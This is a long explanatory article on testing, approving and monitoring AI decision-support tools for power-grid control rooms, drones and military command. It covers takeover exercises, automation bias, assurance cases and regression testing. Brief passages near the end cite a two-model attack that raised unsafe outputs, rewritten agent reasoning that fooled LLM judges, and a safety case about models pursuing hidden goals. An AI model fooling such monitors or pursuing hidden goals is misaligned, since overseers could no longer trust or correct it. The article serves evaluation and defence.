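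The drones raised a legal problem. Participants reported that government agencies give varying guidance on which detection equipment utilities may use. US aviation rules also treat drones like any other aircraft, so utilities are reluctant to interfere with one in flight. Utility Dive reports that NERC's main recommendation on drones was for the US and Canadian governments to work with industry to identify equipment that utilities can legally use.

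No hardware rig would have revealed that problem. But when a GridEx message tells a control room that half its data have disappeared, the data are still there, so no software has to cope without them. To test the switching tool during the exercise, the grid company could cut off the data to a copy of the tool when the message arrives.

### Losing satellite positioning

For the drone from the earlier examples, the equivalent fault is a jammed or false satellite positioning signal.

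In May 2023, a team from the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a replacement for satellite positioning on a C-17 transport aircraft. The Earth's magnetic field varies slightly from place to place, so an aircraft can estimate its position by comparing magnetic readings with a map of the field. The aircraft's own metal and electronics distort those readings, so the team used a neural network to remove the distortion during the flight.

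In 2025 the Australian company Q-CTRL published results for its magnetic navigation system, which learns to correct for the aircraft's interference during flight. The company compared it with a high-grade inertial system, with neither using satellite positioning. In the air, the magnetic system's position error was 11 to 46 times smaller. Its smallest error at the end of a flight was 22 metres. These figures come from the company that sells the system, but they are useful because they compare it with the equipment it would replace.

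Both sets of flights tested how well an aircraft can navigate without satellites. An army also needs to know what happens when the signal disappears or becomes false during a mission, and a test of that has to last long enough for errors in the fallback navigation to build up. A small constant error in an inertial sensor's acceleration reading produces a position error that grows with the square of time. If the reading is off by 0.001 metres per second squared, the drone's estimated position is off by about 45 metres after five minutes and 180 metres after ten. If the maximum allowed error is 100 metres, the fallback would pass a five-minute jamming test and fail a ten-minute one.

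Testers can do much of their work on lost or false satellite navigation signals without broadcasting anything. They can disconnect a drone's navigation receiver in flight, or feed it a false signal through a cable in the laboratory. Jamming over the air may disrupt civilian aircraft and telephones, so it requires official permission and usually a remote range. Some flights with real jamming are still worthwhile, because a strong jammer may also affect the drone's radio link or other electronics, which disconnecting the receiver would not show.

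A false signal is the harder test because the drone still appears to have a valid position. The camera model should detect that the ground below doesn't match the map at the reported position. But to save computing time, the software might use the satellite position to choose which part of the map to search. It would then search only near the false position and might accept the best match there. The camera would seem to confirm the satellite signal even though its result depended on that signal. Xia found the same weakness in the ordinary safety gate. The test team can check for this by gradually shifting the reported position in a simulator and recording how far it moves before the drone rejects it.

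## Testing the operators together with the AI

The switching tool only gives advice, so the operator is the last check on a bad recommendation. Designers of such tools often treat this arrangement as a safeguard in itself. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024), a set of slides about future control rooms, states that the "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI". This gives the operator the authority to reject a bad recommendation, but whether they would notice one in the middle of a storm needs to be tested.

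Defence has the same gap. The US directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't cover software that only recommends targets or courses of action, as Maven did in Iran. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of scrutiny to a "flawed presumption" that such software preserves human judgement.

Adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably improve decisions. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. But a pair can do worse than its better member and still beat the operator working alone, and a grid company needs to make that second comparison first.

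### How a tool that is 95% right can do harm

Suppose a new version of the switching tool recommends the right action in 950 of 1,000 overloads, but only half the time when a second line is out. Operators accept all of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. Whenever they reject a wrong one, they find a good action themselves.

| | Overloads | Operators right without the tool | Tool right | Operators right with the tool |
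|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line out | 960 | 864 (90%) | 930 | 936 (97.5%) |
| Two lines out | 40 | 34 (85%) | 20 | 24 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 898 (90%) | 950 | 960 (96%) |

The tool cuts the total number of wrong decisions from 102 to 40, but increases those made with two lines out from six to 16. If a wrong decision again leads to a blackout one time in 1,000 with one line out and one time in ten with two, the expected number of blackouts rises from about 0.7 to 1.6.

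In the hard cases, the operators would have to catch 14 of the tool's 20 errors, instead of the four they caught, to do as well as they did alone. It would be easier to make the tool withhold its advice whenever a second line is out.

A more accurate tool may also make its remaining errors harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people followed more wrong advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied.

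### What testers measure

| Measure | How the team obtains it |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Divide the wrong recommendations that operators followed by all the wrong ones they saw |
| Rejection of right advice | Divide the right recommendations that operators turned down by all the right ones they saw |
| Time to notice | Time from the start of the fault to the first sign that the operator knows about it |
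| Time to take over | Time from noticing to the first correct action using the fallback |
| Workload | Use a questionnaire, a heart-rate sensor or both |
| Performance without the AI | Give the same operators similar overloads with the tool switched off |

The team needs both of the first two rates because a change that improves one can worsen the other. Operators who reject everything never accept an error, but they get no benefit from the tool. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

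Operators can also fail to act because the tool raised no alert, so the test needs some overloads that the tool does not flag.

In NASA's Task Load Index, a common workload questionnaire, people rate things such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Heart data can supplement these ratings, because the interval between heartbeats tends to vary less when mental workload rises.

### A pilot with one participant

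Few experiments have tested grid operators working with an AI adviser. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, ran a pilot in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Their early-stage tool, ACAT, used a neural network to recommend actions in contingency analysis. In this task, operators check whether losing a single component would push equipment on the grid past its limits, and fix the problem in advance.

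One participant worked through seven scenarios on a standard test network, with and without ACAT. He took longer with ACAT in four of them. In one of the other three, he remembered the answer from earlier runs. He trusted the written procedures more than ACAT in five scenarios. His heart data suggested a higher workload with ACAT in about half the scenarios, but his questionnaire answers showed little difference.

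These figures provide almost no evidence about operators in general. One person did every run, so at worst the runs count as a single trial. He was also new to the network, the tool and the procedures, and he saw each scenario at least twice. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of ACAT on completion time.

A study with one participant can still show that a problem exists. ACAT identified locations by number, whereas operators know them by name. It often recommended cutting off customers, although the participant solved every scenario without doing so. In one scenario, he also made a mistake that a test of the model alone could not have revealed. He found a full solution on the study console, then left out a step on the console that represented the real grid, because he was wrongly confident that fewer actions would be enough.

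### TenneT's senior operators

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, already uses a tool called GridOptions in its control room. The tool recommends ways to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead and shows evidence for and against several options. TenneT tested it with all eight of the senior operators who use it (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*).

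The operators worked through 11 small tasks and scored 90% on average. Four needed no help and nobody failed a task. Three of them then did freer tasks and gave the workload the lowest possible rating, but the researchers had picked two of those three for their good scores. As Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the test included no cases in which the AI gave poorer advice. The results are therefore good evidence that operators can use GridOptions, but they don't show whether operators would catch its errors.

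The results may also not apply to faster decisions. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT's operators to think aloud as they worked. As real time approached, forecasts became more certain but time pressure grew. An operator using the switching tool has about ten minutes, far less time to check a suggestion than one planning for the next day.

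### Experiments with military users

The military experiments are larger, but their results differ. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which researchers built a replica of a real targeting tool and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

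The team found no automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. A lower approval rate also doesn't show by itself that soldiers reject the strikes they should reject.

Kahn and colleagues did separate right advice from wrong. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

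In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct answers, although they had scored 77% in practice. The count probably includes many cadets who had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't distinguish distrust from confidence in a first answer.

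Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Publishing an exaggerated claim about testing could therefore make operators less careful.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations of lethal-force decisions in which participants were easier to mislead than the cadets. The AI's feedback was random, and it reduced participants' accuracy by about 20% in both simulations. The cadets may have done better partly because they could check the advice against the picture in the easier rounds.

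The US Air Force has focused on speed and quality in its DASH experiments. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that AI tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams without them. People working unaided typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026).

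A crew that receives 30 times as many options has many more to check, so a test of the crew and the AI together should measure how often the crew picks a bad one.

### What medicine adds

Some of the clearest evidence on how people respond to wrong AI advice comes from hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A grid company with senior staff should expect wrong advice to mislead them too, though less often than it misleads inexperienced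 staff.

Explanations may not solve this problem. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports on a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged which patients would need urgent care. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. The most misleading predictions made it more than 100% worse, even when the accompanying data contradicted them. In the Israeli experiment, extra detail closed the gap but made people more willing to follow the AI, which helps only if the AI is right.

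Operators can easily miss faults that develop slowly, and a test that includes only sudden failures would not reveal this weakness. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians used an AI system whose reliability declined during the session. Afterwards, only six said unprompted that they had noticed the decline, and when asked directly, only 18 said they had.

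### Takeover exercises

In a takeover exercise, testers remove the AI's help or make it misleading, and see whether the operators can carry on. The grid company needs three versions of this exercise.

To simulate a silent failure, the testers freeze the switching tool during a simulated overload and leave its last recommendation on the screen. They also disable the warning, since a real fault might do the same. Suppose the operator notices after four minutes, takes three more to find the right procedure and work out which lines are overloaded, and needs another four to relieve them. That takes 11 minutes, one more than the limit. If a large clock showing the age of the data let the operator notice after one minute, the operator would finish in eight.

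Testing operators with plausible wrong advice takes more preparation. The testers should use mistakes the tool has made in simulation, because invented errors are often too obvious. The advice also has to pass the power-flow check, for example because the model and the check both use the same false breaker position. Each run needs a clue that a careful operator could find elsewhere, such as in a phone call from the substation, because otherwise operators could catch the error only by luck.

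Colleagues affect the result too. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which clinicians received some unsafe AI recommendations. The researchers recorded whether the clinicians rejected the unsafe advice or asked for senior help, and whether another person could change their minds. A control-room test could include a second operator who is working with the testers and agrees with the tool's bad advice.

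The company can withdraw the tool for a whole shift in the real control room, on a calm day. The tool keeps running in shadow mode, so the company can later compare its recommendations with what the operators did. A full shift shows fatigue and growing backlogs, which a 15-minute run can't, and may reveal jobs that nobody remembered the tool was doing. For the recognition drone, the operators would search video for a full day without any boxes.

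The pass mark should apply to every crew, because the storm may come during the slowest crew's shift.

### Loss of manual skill

People get worse at tasks they stop doing, and the risk depends partly on how much the machine does. In one laboratory experiment, people had trouble returning to manual control after using the most highly automated aid, but they accepted wrong advice even from less automated aids. Operators who still choose and carry out every switching action should therefore keep more skill than operators who watch a machine do it.

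The right interval between exercises depends on the job. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) recommends exams for people who operate AI decision support in lethal operations, and regular certification for their units. US nuclear rules require licensed reactor operators to take an operating test every year. The grid company could start with a yearly exercise, then measure how fast its operators lose the skill and adjust the interval to match.

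Suppose it has 24 operators who have just passed the exercise without the tool. It divides them into three groups of eight and retests each group after a different delay, with ten overloads per operator:

| Time since last practice | Overloads cleared in time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74 of 80 | 92.5% |
| 6 months | 70 of 80 | 87.5% |
| 12 months | 58 of 80 | 72.5% |

If the pass mark is 85%, a yearly exercise is too infrequent. Six months is borderline because the 87.5% result is uncertain by at least seven points either way, so the company might choose four months. Each of the three tests needs a separate group of operators, because taking one test is practice for the next and would make their skill appear to last longer than it does.

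New recruits are a different problem because they have not yet learned to work without the tool. They could spend their first months working without it.

### When people expect trouble

Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they may check the tool's advice more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift. A commenter on Schneier on Security similarly questioned whether the soldiers in the Israeli experiment behaved differently under scrutiny.

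In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, one group read that AI can help reduce human error, and a second group read both this and a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The second group followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations. A briefing that mentions possible AI faults could therefore improve the results of an exercise without making the control room any safer.

Testers can reduce the effect by making errors as rare as they are in service, but this requires many more runs. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, an operator who works through 40 overloads sees only two errors. Collecting 60 responses to wrong advice would take 30 operators and 1,200 runs, or 300 hours at 15 minutes each. TenneT's tool had only eight users. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has dealt with a shortage of operators by running large control-room experiments with novices, then checking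 the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full simulator. The second step is essential because novices may not share experts' habits.

The company can also present the exercise as storm practice and not mention the AI in the briefing. To be fair to staff, it should tell them in advance, without giving dates, that some exercises during the year will contain hidden faults, and it should explain everything afterwards.

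Airports test screeners during normal work. Their software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that it was a test. An army could add false boxes to the drone's video on training flights. The grid company shouldn't plant bad advice in a live control room, where an operator might act on it.

The company can compare the simulator exercise with its everyday records. Suppose operators in the simulator study each recommendation for 90 seconds and accept 80% of them, but in service they take 20 seconds and accept 97% of similar ones. The company should then treat the share of errors operators caught in the exercise as a best case.

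## From test results to approval, and when the evidence expires

The grid company now has results from simulations, the hardware rig and exercises with its operators. An official still has to decide whether they justify letting the switching tool advise a control room. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into three parts:

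- The claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use.
- The evidence is what testers have observed that bears on the claim.
- The argument explains why results from the test conditions support a claim about the system in service.

### A short case for the switching tool

The company's main claim might be that version 7 of the tool is acceptable for advising trained operators in this control room when one line is out. Nobody can test that directly, so the company splits it into smaller claims:

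| Smaller claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of first recommendations are harmful | 300 simulated overloads, with no harmful recommendation | The overloads are a random sample of the expected mix, and readings arrive every four seconds, as in the control room |
| The simulator is accurate enough | Simulated line loadings within 3% of the recorded ones in 40 recent trips | The recorded trips cover the same lines and seasons as the simulated ones |
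| The tool warns of at least 95% of data faults | 60 faults on the hardware rig, with 60 warnings | The rig uses the control room's own computers and software |
| Operators can cope if the tool fails | Every crew cleared its overloads within ten minutes after testers froze the tool, the slowest in 9 minutes 45 seconds | The crews did not know when a fault was coming |

The claims depend on each other. If the simulator is inaccurate, for example, the 300 clean runs say little about the real grid.

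The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems advises teams to develop the case together with the system. An empty cell in the table then shows which test is missing, while there is still time to run it. The guidebook also warns that a full case takes a lot of work to maintain and can become complicated.

### Changing one condition

Suppose the company hires a new network contractor, and readings now arrive every 30 seconds instead of every four. The argument in the first row is now false, because the tool may combine new breaker positions with line loadings that are up to 30 seconds old. The tool, the results of the 300 clean runs and the claim the company wants to make have not changed.

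A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe the opposite. The slower readings undercut the case without showing that the tool is dangerous. The company can check whether it is by repeating the 300 simulated overloads with the slower readings, which takes under three minutes. If nine recommendations are harmful, the measured rate is 3%, and the company has a rebutting defeater.

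The same change affects the last row. Waiting for a reading could add as much as 26 seconds to an operator's response time, which would push the slowest crew past ten minutes. A company that kept only a list of passed tests could easily miss both problems, because every test on the list would still be marked as passed.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). He also described a "culture of paper safety", according to MIT's *risk management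 in the oil and gas industry*.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research indicating that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the criticism to AI developers, who write cases for their own systems and may aim to show that those systems are safe instead of assessing them impartially.

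*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists three complaints besides bias: engineers get too little guidance on building good arguments, the method depends on the regulator's culture, and cases express uncertainty poorly.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some critics start from false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also point out that most safety activities haven't been shown to work or to be worth their cost. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers another method, but it doesn't show that assurance cases work.

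A more practical reply is to make the search for objections part of the job. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a systematic, documented search for these objections, which it calls "defeaters", and describes a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of engineers using defeaters on real systems. Outside reviewers also help, but they typically visit only occasionally and late in the work.

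The company could pay a separate team to argue that the switching tool is unfit for use, and give that team the records of abandoned and failed tests as well as the successful ones. The team's argument will be weak if its members report to the manager who bought the tool.

Putting a single number on confidence in the whole case is less promising. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these techniques usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. The official would learn more from a list of unresolved objections than from a statement that the company is "93% confident".

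An official who approves a tool without an assurance case still has to assume that the test conditions resemble the real ones. Writing that assumption down in an assurance case at least lets other people challenge it.

### Graded approval

Approval can begin with a narrow use and widen as evidence accumulates. The Department of Defense guidebook describes task-based certification, in which testers qualify an autonomous system only for tasks on which it has proved trustworthy, much as they would qualify a human operator. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for a shared framework for agentic systems in power grids, vehicles, computing and communications, modelled on the graded certification used in aviation and car safety.

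The grid company could grade the switching tool's permissions like this:

| Permission | Evidence needed first | What remains uncertain | Owner of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise when one line is out | The case above | How the tool behaves in ice storms, which the simulator leaves out | Control-room manager, who turns the tool off during ice warnings |
| Advise when a second line is out | 299 clean runs of that kind, and crews who catch planted errors | Whether the simulated cases match real ones, of which there are about three a year | Head of network planning, who reviews each real case within a week |
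| Reclose one breaker without asking | Clean trials of an independent safety check, including trials with false readings | Whether an attacker could falsify both sources of data | Chief engineer, who reviews the permission every six months |

Each owner is a named person with the power to restrict the tool. Without an owner, everyone may know about the missing ice storms and assume someone else is dealing with them.

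However well a tool does its present job, the evidence for widening its permission has to come from the harder task it would take on. There is also a risk that permissions are widened but never narrowed, because managers promise savings from the next grade of permission before the tests are complete.

Testers can plot failures against time to estimate when a system will be good enough for its next grade. The guidebook cautions that most of these growth curves don't account for changes in the environment. Testers can use a curve to schedule the next test, but permission should depend on the result of that test.

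### Agents in military command

Graded approval is harder with agentic systems, which choose their own steps and tools. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

In August, Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence existing test methods can justify in such agents. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from Western military organisations, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. For each method, they identified what it assumes about the system being tested and considered whether an agent would satisfy that assumption. They also interviewed a dozen experts selected through personal relationships.

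They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them. The cases below are their own hypothetical scenarios.

Specifiability means that testers can describe the system well enough beforehand to design tests. It covers three assumptions:

- Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try an example of each. Suppose an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and also moving the unit that screens the main force an hour before the force is committed. Both proposals are "reassign a unit", so a tester might try only the harmless one.
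- Testers know the inputs in advance. An agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships decides which sensors to query. When testers change the conditions, the agent may consult different sources, and they can't easily tell which change affected the result.
- The connections to other systems are fixed. If an ally's system joins a coalition network during an operation, it brings its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules. The list of connections that testers certified is immediately out of date.

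Stability means that a description remains true from one trial to the next and throughout the system's service. It also covers three assumptions:

- Repeated trials sample the same process. Two military staffs could give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, although neither made a mistake. Testers have to measure how widely the plans vary.
- Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. When one watch officer relieves another, the ship-tracking agent passes on its own inferences along with the actual observations. Those stored inferences affect its behaviour but did not exist during the test. The software version is the same, so nothing prompts a retest.
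- The objective stays fixed. An agent may reorder a campaign's priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent. The new list of priorities could look identical in both cases.

Composability means that tests of the parts reliably predict how the whole will perform. Suppose one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan could be sound, but if the plans are based on different positions and timetables for the same forces, the combined plan will fail. Tests of the individual agents would not reveal the conflict.

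Supervisability means that a human operator understands the system and has the attention, authority and time to stop it. An agent that constantly proposes new tasks for units determines how much an officer has to check, and the officer has the least time when the fighting is heaviest. A high approval rate may mean that the proposals are good or that the officer has stopped reading them.

These problems mostly affect the argument in an assurance case. An agent may pass every test, and the claim may be the right one to make, but the test results no longer support the claim because the agent and its conditions in service don't match those tested closely enough.

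### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues then derived ten claims that testers might still be able to support, covering the first three groups:

| Claim | Possible method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded mission | Declare the role and conditions, then sample scenarios from them, as makers of self-driving cars do | War is harder to describe in advance than roads |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks right | Check every recorded step and tool call | Open-ended reasoning may have no agreed right answer |
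| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules first | Block forbidden tool calls before they run | A commander's goal is vaguer than a rule that software can enforce |
| Testers can separate a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeat the same task many times to measure the variation | A good average can hide severe local instability |
| Testers can find the cause of a change | Replay recorded runs, or alter one stored memory at a time | Developers rarely record where each memory came from |
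| Corrections reach every affected part in time | Trace which plans and memories relied on the wrong item | Harm can build up before every copy is corrected |
| Testers can re-establish confidence in the assembled system | Test the whole system with different arrangements of agents | Methods for attacking whole systems are immature |
| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Distort messages and measure the effect | Agents often exchange free text instead of fixed formats |
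| Testers can trace a failure to its source | Plant known errors at handovers | Checks may miss an error in a well-formed message |
| Testers can detect new behaviour that arises from the combination | Monitor coordination and tool use for drift | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The first four are the most promising. Richard and colleagues conclude that narrow claims about bounded missions, correct steps, enforced rules and measured variation can be recovered if the methods mature. The documented record doesn't support the broad claim that an agentic system as a whole will behave acceptably.

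Some of the methods themselves need testing. Developers often use one language model to judge another's recorded steps. In the first expert-annotated benchmark of such judges, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider such judges better suited to exploring failures than to certification.

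The claims about groups of agents have the weakest support. In one experiment that the study cites, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which produced such outputs less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment didn't involve a military system, but it shows why it isn't enough for each part to pass testing separately. Measuring whether a group works better is also difficult. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

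The authors did not assess supervisability, except for the channel through which people give the agent instructions. To assess it, testers would need experiments with human operators, which were outside the practices reviewed. They would also need a stable measure of the agent's performance, because they must know how good an agent is to judge whether an officer trusts it too much. Takeover exercises like the grid company's would be a start, but their results could become outdated as the agent's memory grows.

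Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods and ran no tests, so the study is a better guide to what a test plan should include than to how badly agents perform. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. An army could check the assumption about stored memory fairly easily by giving the same tasks to a newly installed agent and to a copy that has been in service for three months.

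### Twenty steps at 99%

Suppose the grid company considers an agent that restores power after a blackout by carrying out 20 switching steps in order. Each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one failure spoils the restoration. The chance of completing all 20 is:

0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82

So 18% of restorations would fail. To complete 95% of them, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.74% per step. Longer tasks are more demanding still:

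| Number of steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

Steps in a real restoration are seldom independent, because each one uses the results of earlier ones. Small errors in the agent's picture of the grid might raise its failure rate by 0.2 percentage points with every step, from 1% on the first to 4.8% on the twentieth. It would then complete only 55% of restorations, even though tests of single steps from a clean start would still show a 99% success rate.

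Dependence can also make the simple calculation too pessimistic. If the agent never fails in nine blackouts out of ten but fails on 10% of steps in the tenth, it still succeeds on an average of 99% of steps, and it completes 91% of restorations. The company therefore has to test whole restorations, including difficult ones.

An agent that detects and corrects half of its failed steps would complete about 90%. But Al-Refai and colleagues note that some actions have irreversible effects. If the agent destroys a damaged transformer by reconnecting it, it can't correct the mistake afterwards.

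### When evidence expires

Evidence expires when the system or its surroundings no longer match the tested ones closely enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other physical AI systems, lists changes that can end a claim without any obvious failure, including recalibrated sensors, new users and updates to a cloud service. For the restoration agent, four changes matter most:

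| Change | Example | Evidence that may survive | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer retrains the model | Validation of the simulator | Whole restorations, then exercises with crews |
| New tool | The agent can now send repair crews to a substation | Tests of tasks in which software blocks the new tool | Tasks that use the tool, including with false data |
| Stored memory | The agent has learned to ignore an alarm that was often false | Tests of rules that separate software enforces | The same tasks with a copy of the memory from service |
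| Changed environment | A new data centre adds 300 megawatts of demand | Tests of how the software handles missing data | Restorations with the new pattern of demand |

Changes to stored memory are the easiest to overlook because nobody announces them. The company could wipe the memory after every shift, but it would lose any useful information the agent had gathered. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and periodically running it on a sample of the live inputs. If the agent disagrees with the copy on 2% of cases in January and 9% in June, its memory has probably changed its behaviour.

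Engineers then have to work out which of the two versions is right. The frozen copy also doesn't protect against a changed environment. When the data centre opens, both versions could make the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot pursue hidden goals. The paper recommends that safety cases in use state the conditions that would invalidate them and the events that require a reassessment, because without these even a well-built case "degrades silently".

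A fixed expiry date is also useful because it catches changes that nobody noticed, but it can't replace the other conditions. With a yearly review in January, a data centre that opened in February would go unexamined for 11 months.

### Regression tests

After changing a system, engineers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. Developers can compare versions using the permanent set, and the fresh set shows whether they have only fitted the system to familiar cases.

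*RADE* also defines a simple measure of change between versions:

D = Pr[g<sub>old</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>new</sub>(x)]

Here g(x) is the type of outcome a version chooses for case x, such as answering, declining or asking a person. If the old and new versions of the switching tool choose different types of outcome in 30 of 1,000 stored overloads, D is 3%. Engineers should inspect those 30, although some may be improvements. D does not count cases where both versions recommend an action but name different breakers, so the team must also score the recommendations.

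An update can raise the average score and still make the tool more dangerous. Suppose the old version was right in 970 of the 1,000 overloads and the new one in 975. The new version corrected 17 errors, all with one line out, and introduced 12 new ones, ten of them with two lines out. At the earlier rates of one blackout per 1,000 wrong decisions with one line out and one per ten with two lines out, the new errors would cause about one blackout and the corrections would prevent about 0.02, assuming operators follow the advice.

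Comparing each version only with the previous one can also let small increases in harm add up. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers claims that a new version is as safe as the last. Suppose the company accepts an update on that basis if the rate of harmful recommendations rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points. A tool that starts at 0.4% could reach 1.2% after four updates, above the 1% limit, without failing any comparison. The company should also check every version against the original limit.

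Agents need to be tested over repeated runs, because a single pass or failure may be due to chance. If the old version of an agent completes a restoration in 17 of 20 runs and the new version in 14 of 20, the difference could easily be luck. If they succeed in 170 and 140 of 200 runs, the difference is almost certainly not due to luck.

Some updates don't need the full set of tests. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends isolating safety-critical code from the rest so that testers can check minor changes quickly. Quick checks matter more now that the Pentagon wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their release. Someone still has to decide which code is critical, and a change that seems minor can affect safety. For example, if a new screen layout shrinks the clock that shows the age of the data, operators may take longer to notice that the tool has frozen.

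### Monitoring and withdrawal

Monitoring in service can reveal changes that nobody declared, but an alarm may not identify the cause. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond, notes that a wrong prediction may result from a poor model, a changed environment, a faulty sensor or an attack. It therefore recommends linking each signal to a response, such as taking another measurement, switching to a backup or stopping. It also warns that a system can adapt successfully to new conditions and no longer be safe.

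Like a defence programme, the grid company should decide in advance what will trigger new tests. It can also agree on its immediate responses:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for resuming full use |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful recommendation | Turn off advice for that kind of overload | Engineers find the cause, and the corrected tool completes 299 clean runs of that kind |
| Operators reject 15% of recommendations in a month, instead of the usual 5% | Have a second operator check all advice | Engineers have explained the rejections and corrected any fault |
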